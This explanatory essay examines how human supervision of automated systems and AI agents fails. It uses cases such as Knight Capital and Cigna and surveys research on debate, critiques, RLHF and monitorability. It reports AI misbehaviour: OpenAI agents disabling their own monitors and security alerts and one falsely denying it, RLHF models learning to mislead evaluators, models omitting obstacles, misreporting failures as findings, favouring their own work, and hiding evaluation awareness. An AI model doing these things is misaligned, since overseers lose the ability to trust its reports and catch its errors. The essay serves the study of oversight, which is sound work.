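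Remote staff also help robots, sometimes by operating them directly. When the robot maker 1X began taking orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it said customers could book an employee to guide the robot through chores it could not yet do. An employee steering a robot around a kitchen can attend to only that machine. The employee needs different knowledge from a taxi assistant, such as how to handle fragile or hot objects and what the owner does not want touched.

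A remote assistant could also become a moral crumple zone. If the assistant wrongly approves a car's request to proceed, the record contains a clear human error. It may not show that the image was blurred, that the request left out an approaching cyclist, or that 20 other cars were waiting. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* suggests that logs should record what operators could see when they approved a decision. Logs for remote assistants would also need to record how long the assistant had to answer and how many other requests were waiting.

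## How does supervision fail in offices that use automated systems?

An error in office work may be only a wrong figure in an account, and it can recur for months before anyone looks for it, whereas people know at once when a car or an airliner has crashed.

On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, saw that something was wrong as soon as the market opened, but they did not know which of the firm's own programs was causing it. In 45 minutes the firm made trades that cost it more than $460 million.

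### Knight Capital: which code was trading?

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, Knight set out to install new router code on eight servers, but a technician missed one, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

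The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened, that setting started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or almost 19,000 for each order.

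Staff had a chance to find the fault earlier. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Even a careful reader might have been reassured that an old function was disabled, unless they knew that Power Peg should have been removed.

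Once trading began, senior staff saw positions building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not show limits, so staff had to remember them. The screen also had no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell which source the positions came from.

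They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made matters worse, because Power Peg started on those servers too. Undoing a change is often sensible when a system fails the same day, and it would have worked if the new code had been at fault. Staff who knew that one server had missed the update could have repaired or disconnected that server.

Knight's technicians could also have disconnected the whole router without knowing the cause, much as locking out a robot protects a factory worker who does not know what would restart it. But Knight had no guidance on when to do this. The technicians kept looking for the fault while the router traded, losing an average of about $10 million a minute.

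The technicians' lack of knowledge was only partly to blame. Few people could have traced the fault within minutes to changes made in 2003 and 2005. The SEC put more weight on missing controls, such as a check that compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it, or an automatic stop when the firm exceeded its limits. Knight had reviewed its controls the year before, but the reviewers mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

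Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices, a mistake that cost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders. In 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case over the router, without admitting or denying the findings. This was the SEC's first enforcement action under its rule on controlling the risks of market access.

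### Cigna: how long does a doctor need?

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had the expertise for their task, but it is disputed whether they had the time and information to use it.

Cigna's process, called PxDx for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the pair is on an approved list, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Many US states require such a review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

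In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to submit 50 denials. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

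Former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records when they signed. A doctor who sees only the codes can do little more than confirm that they do not match, which the software has already established.

Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with Cigna insurance, had bone pain, and his physician suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test, calling it medically unnecessary. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although finding a deficiency was the purpose of the test. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and decided the test was justified.

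This case does not show how many of the other denials were wrong, and appeals would not show it either, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

The savings depended partly on keeping the review short. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor examine the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, so ordinary reviews would probably have cost more than they saved.

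Cigna rejects ProPublica's account. The company says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and the check happens after treatment, so patients do not miss out on care. A physician who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim. Cigna also says the savings go to its clients and the software is simple code matching without algorithms or AI. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no other figure. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence.

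Doctors never see the claims behind the 94% figure, so it is not evidence about the quality of their review. Cigna's argument about its policies is stronger. If a policy correctly settles whether a test is necessary, a doctor may need only a moment to apply it. But the doctor then adds almost no medical judgment, and the review does little to protect a patient whose case the policy does not fit.

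Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge in California, Dale Drozd, let part of the case continue, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Cigna had argued that it met its health plans' requirements because its doctors were the ones using the algorithm. Drozd found that the plans' wording did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed the legal claims for the unpaid benefits themselves, as well as three plaintiffs whose insurance claims had not gone through PxDx. At this stage he was deciding only whether the patients had a plausible case, not whether their allegations were true.

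On 24 August 2026, both sides asked for more time in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, two named plaintiffs remained, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the court had set a trial for 30 November 2027. Other patients are pursuing a similar case in Connecticut.

### OpenAI: what could the programmers see?

Expertise was not enough to supervise AI agents in two recent cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. The staff who direct agents inside the company presumably know both programming and the agents better than most supervisors do, but the agents had weakened the systems that were supposed to show what they were doing.

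Two OpenAI agents were doing routine coding work. *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent later falsely told its user that it had not removed a monitor.

In the other case, the agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). When no alerts arrive, the team cannot tell whether they have been switched off or there is nothing to report. The person who gave the instruction had meant it for a different part of the work, and so had little reason to think about security alerts.

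The programmer who received the false denial could have found the change by reading the code. But the agent had removed the monitor to make the program match an existing one, so comparing the two would not have shown that anything was missing. To find the change, the programmer had to know that the new program needed a monitor and check for it without relying on the agent's answer.

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found several other cases in which agents had launched software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation, and it has not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring. The cause matters a great deal for training the next model but less to the programmer, who received a false answer in either case and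 needs to check the monitor by some means the agent cannot change.

### An invented example: the crate refunds

Knight's failure lasted less than an hour, and OpenAI disclosed its two cases within three weeks. A less dramatic error can last much longer, as in the following invented example.

A bakery chain receives 6,000 invoices a month, and three experienced clerks approve them. In January it buys software that reads each invoice and recommends whether to pay. At the end of the month the clerks leave, and the chain appoints one supervisor, who used to manage a customer-service team and has had half a day of training on the software. The supervisor must approve every payment and has a target of 300 invoices a day, which leaves about 90 seconds for each.

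One supplier delivers drinks in returnable crates. Each month it bills the chain €40,000 and sends a credit note for €2,500 in crate deposits, which reduces the amount the chain owes to €37,500. In February the supplier changes its billing system, and the new credit notes no longer have a minus sign. The chain's software processes them as ordinary bills, so the chain now pays €42,500 a month, €5,000 too much.

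As a safeguard, the software alerts the supervisor if a supplier's monthly total differs by more than 15% from the average of the previous three months.

| Month | What happens | What an experienced clerk would have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| January | The clerks compare the software's results with their own and find them accurate. They leave without writing down how crate refunds work. | The handover notes do not mention refunds. |
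| February | The software misreads the first new credit note. The total is 13% above average, so there is no alert. The supervisor sees a familiar supplier and an ordinary amount, and approves it. | The heading says "credit note", and returned crates should bring money back. |
| March | The software repeats the error. February's overpayment has raised the average, so the total is now only 8.5% above it. | The supplier's monthly statement shows that the chain overpaid by €5,000 in February. |
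| April | The supervisor meets the target again and receives a bonus. | The chain has had no crate refund for three months. |
| May | The three-month average reaches €42,500, so the wrong total now counts as normal. | The chain is paying more for drinks without buying more. |
| June | A manager tests the software by comparing its readings with the payments that the supervisor approved. They agree 99.8% of the time. | The test counts a misread credit note as correct if the supervisor approved it. |
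| July | Because of this result, the chain lets the software pay established suppliers by itself. The supervisor now sees only the alerts. | Suppliers with refunds still need a separate check. |
| August | The supplier refunds €5,000 after a busy summer and types this credit note by hand, with a minus sign. The software reads it correctly, but the total of €35,000 is 18% below average and causes an alert. The supervisor sees six months of positive amounts and deletes the minus sign, so the chain pays €45,000. | The software was right this time. |
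| September | The supplier's usual credit notes return, and so does the usual error. | The supplier's statement shows that the overpayment has reached €40,000. |
| October | An outside auditor asks the supplier to confirm the balance at the end of September. The supplier replies that it owes the chain €45,000. | The chain could have learned this from the supplier in March. |

The supervisor has far more time per case than Cigna's doctors reportedly had, but does not know what a credit note from this supplier means. Asking the supplier would help, but a ten-minute call takes as long as approving six or seven invoices, and only invoices count toward the target. A supervisor who made several such calls a day would look less productive than one who made none.

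Review does the most damage in August, when the software finally reads the document correctly and the supervisor overrules it. This seems careful to the supervisor because an alert prompted the check and the supplier's history supported the change, but that history consisted of the supervisor's own mistaken approvals.

The automation may still have paid for itself, because the chain can probably recover the €45,000 and has saved at least two salaries. But the auditor wrote to only a few suppliers, so nobody yet knows what errors the other accounts contain, or whether those suppliers will be as honest about them. The supervisor's name is on most of the payments, so if the chain looks for someone to blame, the supervisor is likely to become a moral crumple zone.

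Parts of this example have happened. Cigna counted the cases its doctors handled, Knight's monitoring screen left out the limits its viewers needed, and the accounting firm that lost its knowledge of depreciation learned of its mistakes from clients and the tax office. Approval fatigue could make the outcome worse, but the example does not depend on it. The sequence is a guess about how these problems might combine, not evidence of how often they do.

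### How do employers staff and train supervisors?

More companies are putting people in positions like this one. *AI at Work* (2026), a survey by the consultancy BCG, found that the share of respondents whose organisations had integrated AI agents into their workflows had risen from 13% to 30% in a year. Half of respondents said their company had no clear governance for managing teams of people and AI. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only 21% of respondents said they had a mature model for governing agents.

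Other widely cited figures are plans or predictions. In the same Deloitte survey, 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years. In a 2026 survey by KPMG, 57% of leaders expected people to manage and direct AI agents. Another Deloitte publication reports a survey finding that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions, and a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI agents will augment or automate half of business decisions by 2027. The forecast includes decisions that managers make with an agent's advice as well as those that agents make alone, so it does not show how many new supervisors companies will need.

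A third of workers lack training on AI agents, according to HCAMag's *One-third of workers lack training on agentic AI*. Of the human resources professionals surveyed, 61% said their organisation would provide training, and 53% said it would require human oversight. If these answers are accurate, many employers have not yet trained the people who will supervise their agents, and some do not plan to require supervision.

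These surveys are weak evidence about supervision itself. The consultancies sell advice on adopting AI, and "mature governance" can mean a set of policies that no supervisor has used. A company could also train everyone to use an agent without teaching anyone the work the agent has taken over.

Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at the University of Oxford, said in a February 2026 podcast by the Oxford Internet Institute that an employer could satisfy a training checklist by handing a new supervisor two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad. To learn whether the instructions worked, the employer would have to test the supervisor afterwards, which is slower and more expensive. Maxine Setiawan of the consultancy Accenture added that recruiters and other users are often far removed from the developers of their software and may not know how to spot its errors. Both gave expert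 opinions and did not say how common these problems are.

Laux also gave an example in which clear instructions are not enough. A fairness rule for a hiring program requires the less successful group of applicants to be selected at no less than 80% of the other group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the program recommends four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the supervisor should object, but a manager may reply that three and four are roughly the same. With groups this small, adding one woman raises the figure from 75% to 100%. The supervisor therefore has to judge, without guidance from the rule, whether the gap reflects a problem with the program or just the small numbers.

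Companies may also be reducing the number of people who can make such judgments. Fern Halper, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that call centres increasingly give junior employees' work to AI agents and pass the difficult exceptions to people. This would be another case of deskilling, although Halper's account is an observation, not a measurement.

At the IT company Cognizant, software agents need human approval for transactions that meet certain criteria, such as a need for legal review. As its trust in the agents grows, Cognizant is letting them handle more by themselves. Some agents now check others and alert a person when a transaction looks out of scope or context. This saves the supervisor from reading hundreds of routine approvals, but the supervisor sees only the transactions that the checking agent flags as unusual. Such a check could have missed the bakery's crate refunds, which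 no longer looked unusual by May.

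## Can AI tools help people supervise work they do not understand?

Scalable oversight aims to let people judge AI work that exceeds their ability. Other AI systems help the supervisor by pointing out errors, debating the answer, or dividing the work into parts small enough to check. In 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues used the phrase in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for a milder problem, in which people could evaluate a result properly but not often enough. The phrase now usually refers to overseeing work that a person cannot evaluate properly without help.

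AI companies face this problem in their own research. Inc. Russia describes a letter that the leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, sent to the prime minister in November 2026. The average OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. A researcher who only reviewed this work would have about ten minutes to check each hour of it. The AISI leaders warn that once people cannot keep up, companies will have to have other AI systems do the checking, and that errors missed at this stage could affect the next generation of models.

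### Critiques, debate and smaller parts

A critique is a list of faults that one AI finds in another's work, with evidence for each. In the fly test, a critic might report that all the speeds come from one fly and name the column in the file that shows this. The supervisor can then check that column without retracing the whole analysis.

Critics also report faults that do not exist, so the supervisor has to be able to reject bad complaints. Suppose a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a critic complains about 70% of the errors and 10% of the correct decisions. A supervisor who can check the complaints might accept 90% of the valid ones and 10% of the mistaken ones. If accepting a valid complaint fixes an error and accepting a mistaken one creates an error, 28 errors remain. A supervisor who finds all the complaints equally convincing might accept 90% of both kinds, which leaves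 104 errors, more than twice as many as before the review.

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers before a human judge. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one. Suppose one AI claims that 1,024 invoices come to €400,000 and the other disagrees. The first AI must give a total for each half of the invoices, and the judge checks that the two totals add up to €400,000. If the claim is false, at least one of these totals is false, and the other AI disputes that half. They repeat this with the disputed half until, after ten rounds, they disagree about a single invoice. The judge therefore does ten additions and reads one invoice instead of 1,024.

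The judge still has to understand that invoice. If it is one of the bakery's crate refunds, the debate depends on whether a credit note raises or lowers the bill. The judge would not need to know this beforehand, because the debaters could quote an accounting textbook, but would need to recognise that the quotation answers the question.

Irving and colleagues show that, in theory, a judge with limited time could use a debate between perfect debaters to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. If a single AI presented its evidence with no opponent, the judge could settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check. Computer scientists widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

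An honest AI debater may be sure that a long argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a form of debate in which the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent. Their proof requires that small errors in intermediate estimates not change the answer too much, and it is unclear how many real questions meet this condition.

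Decomposition breaks a task into parts that a person can check separately. OpenAI's 2021 paper *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* applied it to novels. A model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. A rater could check each summary against the text it summarised without reading the whole book. About 5% of the book summaries matched the quality of human ones.

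A supervisor who checks a task part by part can still get the whole wrong. If a task has 100 parts and the supervisor has a 99% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right is only about 37%. The supervisor can also miss how the parts connect. A detail in chapter 2 of a novel may look unimportant but explain the murder in chapter 30, and a rater who sees one passage at a time would not know to keep it in a summary. Someone who understands the work may have to decide how to divide it.

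### Experiments with non-expert judges

Early experiments with AI critiques were encouraging. In 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. In 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to find errors in code, found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. These reviewers could read code, however, so the result may not apply to supervisors who do not understand the work.

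In an early test of debate, Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that short written arguments for a right and a wrong answer did not help people with hard reading questions. Later experiments gave the debaters more turns and let them show the judge verified quotations. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

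The judges in these experiments could not see the full text, but any literate adult could understand the quotations from it. A supervisor of medical or engineering work may have the whole record and still not understand it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, a 2024 Google DeepMind study that used weaker AI models as judges, suggests that this difference matters. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but it did not consistently help on mathematics, coding and other tasks where everyone had the same information.

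*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which people judged claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already held strong views. Debate between two AI systems improved their accuracy by about 10% compared with advice from a single system. The gain was larger for people with mainstream beliefs than for sceptics.

A wide gap in ability between the AI and its overseer seems to make these methods less effective. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues modelled supervision as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI. They set the gap at 400 Elo points, which in chess would give the stronger player an expected score of about 91%. The overseer's estimated chance of success was 52% in debate but under 14% in each of three other games, including one where it had to find a flaw planted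 in code. These percentages come from AI models playing games, so they don't predict how well human supervisors would do, but they show how much the result can depend on the kind of task.

### What do raters teach a model?

A rater who wrongly approves answers during a model's training can change every answer the model later gives, whereas a supervisor who wrongly approves a payment affects only that payment.

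In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)),

where *r*A and *r*B are the two answers' scores. Suppose raters cannot judge the substance and choose a polished wrong answer over a plain correct one 70% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the wrong answer higher, by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Hiring more raters of the same kind does not help. Random mistakes cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a preference for polish that the raters share does not.

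Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in 2024, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs, and gave human evaluators 3 to 10 minutes to judge each result. Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after training, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. Without being asked to, the trained models offered invented or selective evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

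The models were small by today's standards, and the evaluators lacked time more than basic skill. With an hour for each program, they might have caught many more of the errors. But the mechanism does not depend on why a rater misses an error, and more time would not help a rater who cannot read code.

A similar problem affected a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

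The problem has not clearly gone away in more recent models. An analysis reported by Nature retested 20 models for 50 traits that researchers had described between 2022 and 2025. According to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, nearly half of the traits had mostly disappeared, but a few had grown stronger, including the tendency to approve of users' preferences. In the newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as reporting that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. Neither finding identifies the cause, but one plausible explanation is that raters prefer reports without bad news. A supervisor who does not know the work depends on the models' reports more than an expert does.

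Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which careless approvals become training data, which would make this worse over time. The loop can arise without any developer intending it, whenever approval stands in for careful review, because training then reinforces the errors that human raters miss. The paper cites evidence only for parts of the loop, such as findings that people trust agreeable models more and treat fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy.

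Mitchell and colleagues accept training on preferences only if someone audits the approvals against an independent measure of supervision quality. To detect the loop, they propose tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its supervisors show signs of fatigue. Training models on feedback from other AI systems avoids tired raters, but it requires AI judges that can tell good work from bad.

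### How well do AI systems judge expert work?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI judges on proposals for AI safety research, which are hard to evaluate because nobody knows in advance which projects will succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

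Claude Fable 5, the best model in the August 2026 results, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Another researcher would choose it an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Almost all of the models scored close enough to 50% that luck could explain their results. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points because there were so few pairs of proposals.

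Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If these are among the 92 pairs, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 in which the proposals answered the same question, which is the kind of comparison someone choosing between two plans for the same project would want help with. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the question.

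Being good at other work does not seem to give a model this kind of judgment. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although Baig and colleagues count both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The human benchmark is weaker than "experienced researchers" may suggest. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model wrote little before answering and could not search the web. The experiment measures how well models reproduce experts' quick preferences, and both the researchers and the models might do better with more time.

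Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met 65% of the requirements in October. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on output length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. A supervisor who knew nothing about such experiments would probably have taken this for an interesting finding.

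In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use an AI judge in place of an expert, because the judge may miss the same errors as the model that did the work and also favour that model's style. An analysis in UA.News similarly found that newer models favoured their own texts over those of people and other models more strongly than older models did. Using a judge from another company may reduce the favouritism, but not the errors that models have in common.

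### When does an explanation help?

An explanation helps a non-expert when it makes the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues showed this using mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). An AI suggested which exit a maze led to and was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI highlighted its route, because following a line is much easier than solving a maze. Even someone who could not have found the right path could see if the line went through a wall.

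Most explanations do not work like this. An AI that recommends refusing a loan because of "irregular income patterns" gives a clerk nothing to check step by step. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. Mitchell and colleagues add that explanations can be wrong, and that users seldom examine them in detail.

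A chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, can sometimes help a supervisor check the model's work. A supervisor who reads that an agent "will use the first fly as a sample" can ask why. But the text may leave out what determined the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by adding hints to questions. When the models used a hint, the chain of thought mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

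Newer models can also do more without writing anything down. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The research behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some are weakening faster than expected.

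AISI tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without written working. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this will not necessarily hide its working in ordinary use, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. But if a model does not write out its working, a supervisor who could have followed each step sees only the answer.

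Anthropic is trying to read a model's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of a model. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the second estimates the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the estimates are close to the original numbers, so the description has to carry much of the information in them.

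This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, but they became more informative as it went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model had detected that it was being evaluated but had not written this down. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods, which a supervisor in an office could not do.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards work that is immediately useful for safety, partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving practical, and Anthropic is starting to build on it in the monitors it runs on models in use. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

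Even a perfect translation would not replace domain expertise. It might show that an agent had noticed a problem and left it out of its report, which any supervisor could act on. But if the agent mistakes a credit note for an ordinary bill, a faithful translation will contain the same mistake.

### Work that comes with its own check

Mathematicians can now sometimes check an AI's proof without judging its reasoning themselves. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that after Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Nobody had to read all 17.4 million lines to know that the proof was correct. A person still has to confirm that the statement at the top is really the Riemann hypothesis,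 because Lean would also accept a valid proof of a different statement. That takes expertise, but the statement is only a few lines long.

Running a program or repeating an analysis is a weaker check, but it often takes little effort. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a 12-week study in which 936 AI agents produced 936 research papers. Overstated results and coding errors could get past reviewers who had only the text. Running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed.

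| Work | Cheapest independent check | What the supervisor still has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement matches the theorem |
| Computer program | Tests that the AI did not write | Which cases the tests should cover |
| Data analysis | Running it again on altered data | How the result should change |
| Supplier payments | The supplier's own statement | Which accounts to compare |
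| Research proposal | None before someone does the research | Almost everything that an expert knows |

AI critics and debaters are most useful for the tasks in the middle of this table, where they can point a supervisor to a test, a file or a document that settles the question. For the research proposal, they can offer only more opinions, which the TASTE results suggest are not yet worth much.

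## What makes human supervision work, and what can replace it?

When nobody can easily check a machine's work, as with a research proposal, supervision depends on the supervisor's own judgment. Employers can do a lot to improve that judgment, or at least to assess it. Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies for weak supervision of AI agents but did not test any of them. Most come from earlier research, often on other kinds of automation, and two are new proposals that nobody has tested.

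### Who should supervise?

An employer can replace a supervisor who lacks domain expertise with an expert, after watching the expert do a sample of the work without the machine. Experiments with specialists support this remedy only in part. Sánchez notes that in the mammogram experiment, experience reduced the effect of wrong advice but did not remove it. Experts are also expensive, and employers often buy the machine so that they need fewer of them.

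Asking supervisors how confident they feel cannot replace a test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that were easy to miss. People were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. They ran generic checks, failed to look for evidence that would show whether the output was correct, or misread the evidence they had. For example, running a payroll program to see whether it finishes is a generic check, and a better one is to enter a worker whose correct pay the supervisor already knows.

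A better display can also raise confidence more than accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Planted errors

Airports test their baggage screeners while they work. Software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button when something looks suspicious and learns at once whether the item was fake. Without such tests, nobody would know what a screener had missed. The tests also make threats appear on screen more often, which should help screeners spot them. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

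Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million tests in which screeners had to spot fake prohibited items. The tests were taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The researchers compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake items had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real one, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

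A few tests per person are not enough to rank screeners. With about 100 fake items each, roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. If *r* is this share, called the reliability, then giving *k* times as many tests changes it to

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Doubling the number to 200 therefore raises the reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person.

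The same method could work in an office. About 2.9% of bags at the airport contained a fake item, and at that rate a supervisor who approves 300 invoices a day would receive 100 planted errors in about 12 working days. An employer needs far fewer than 100 to discover that someone cannot do the job at all, because a person who catches half of all serious errors has less than one chance in 1,000 of missing ten in a row.

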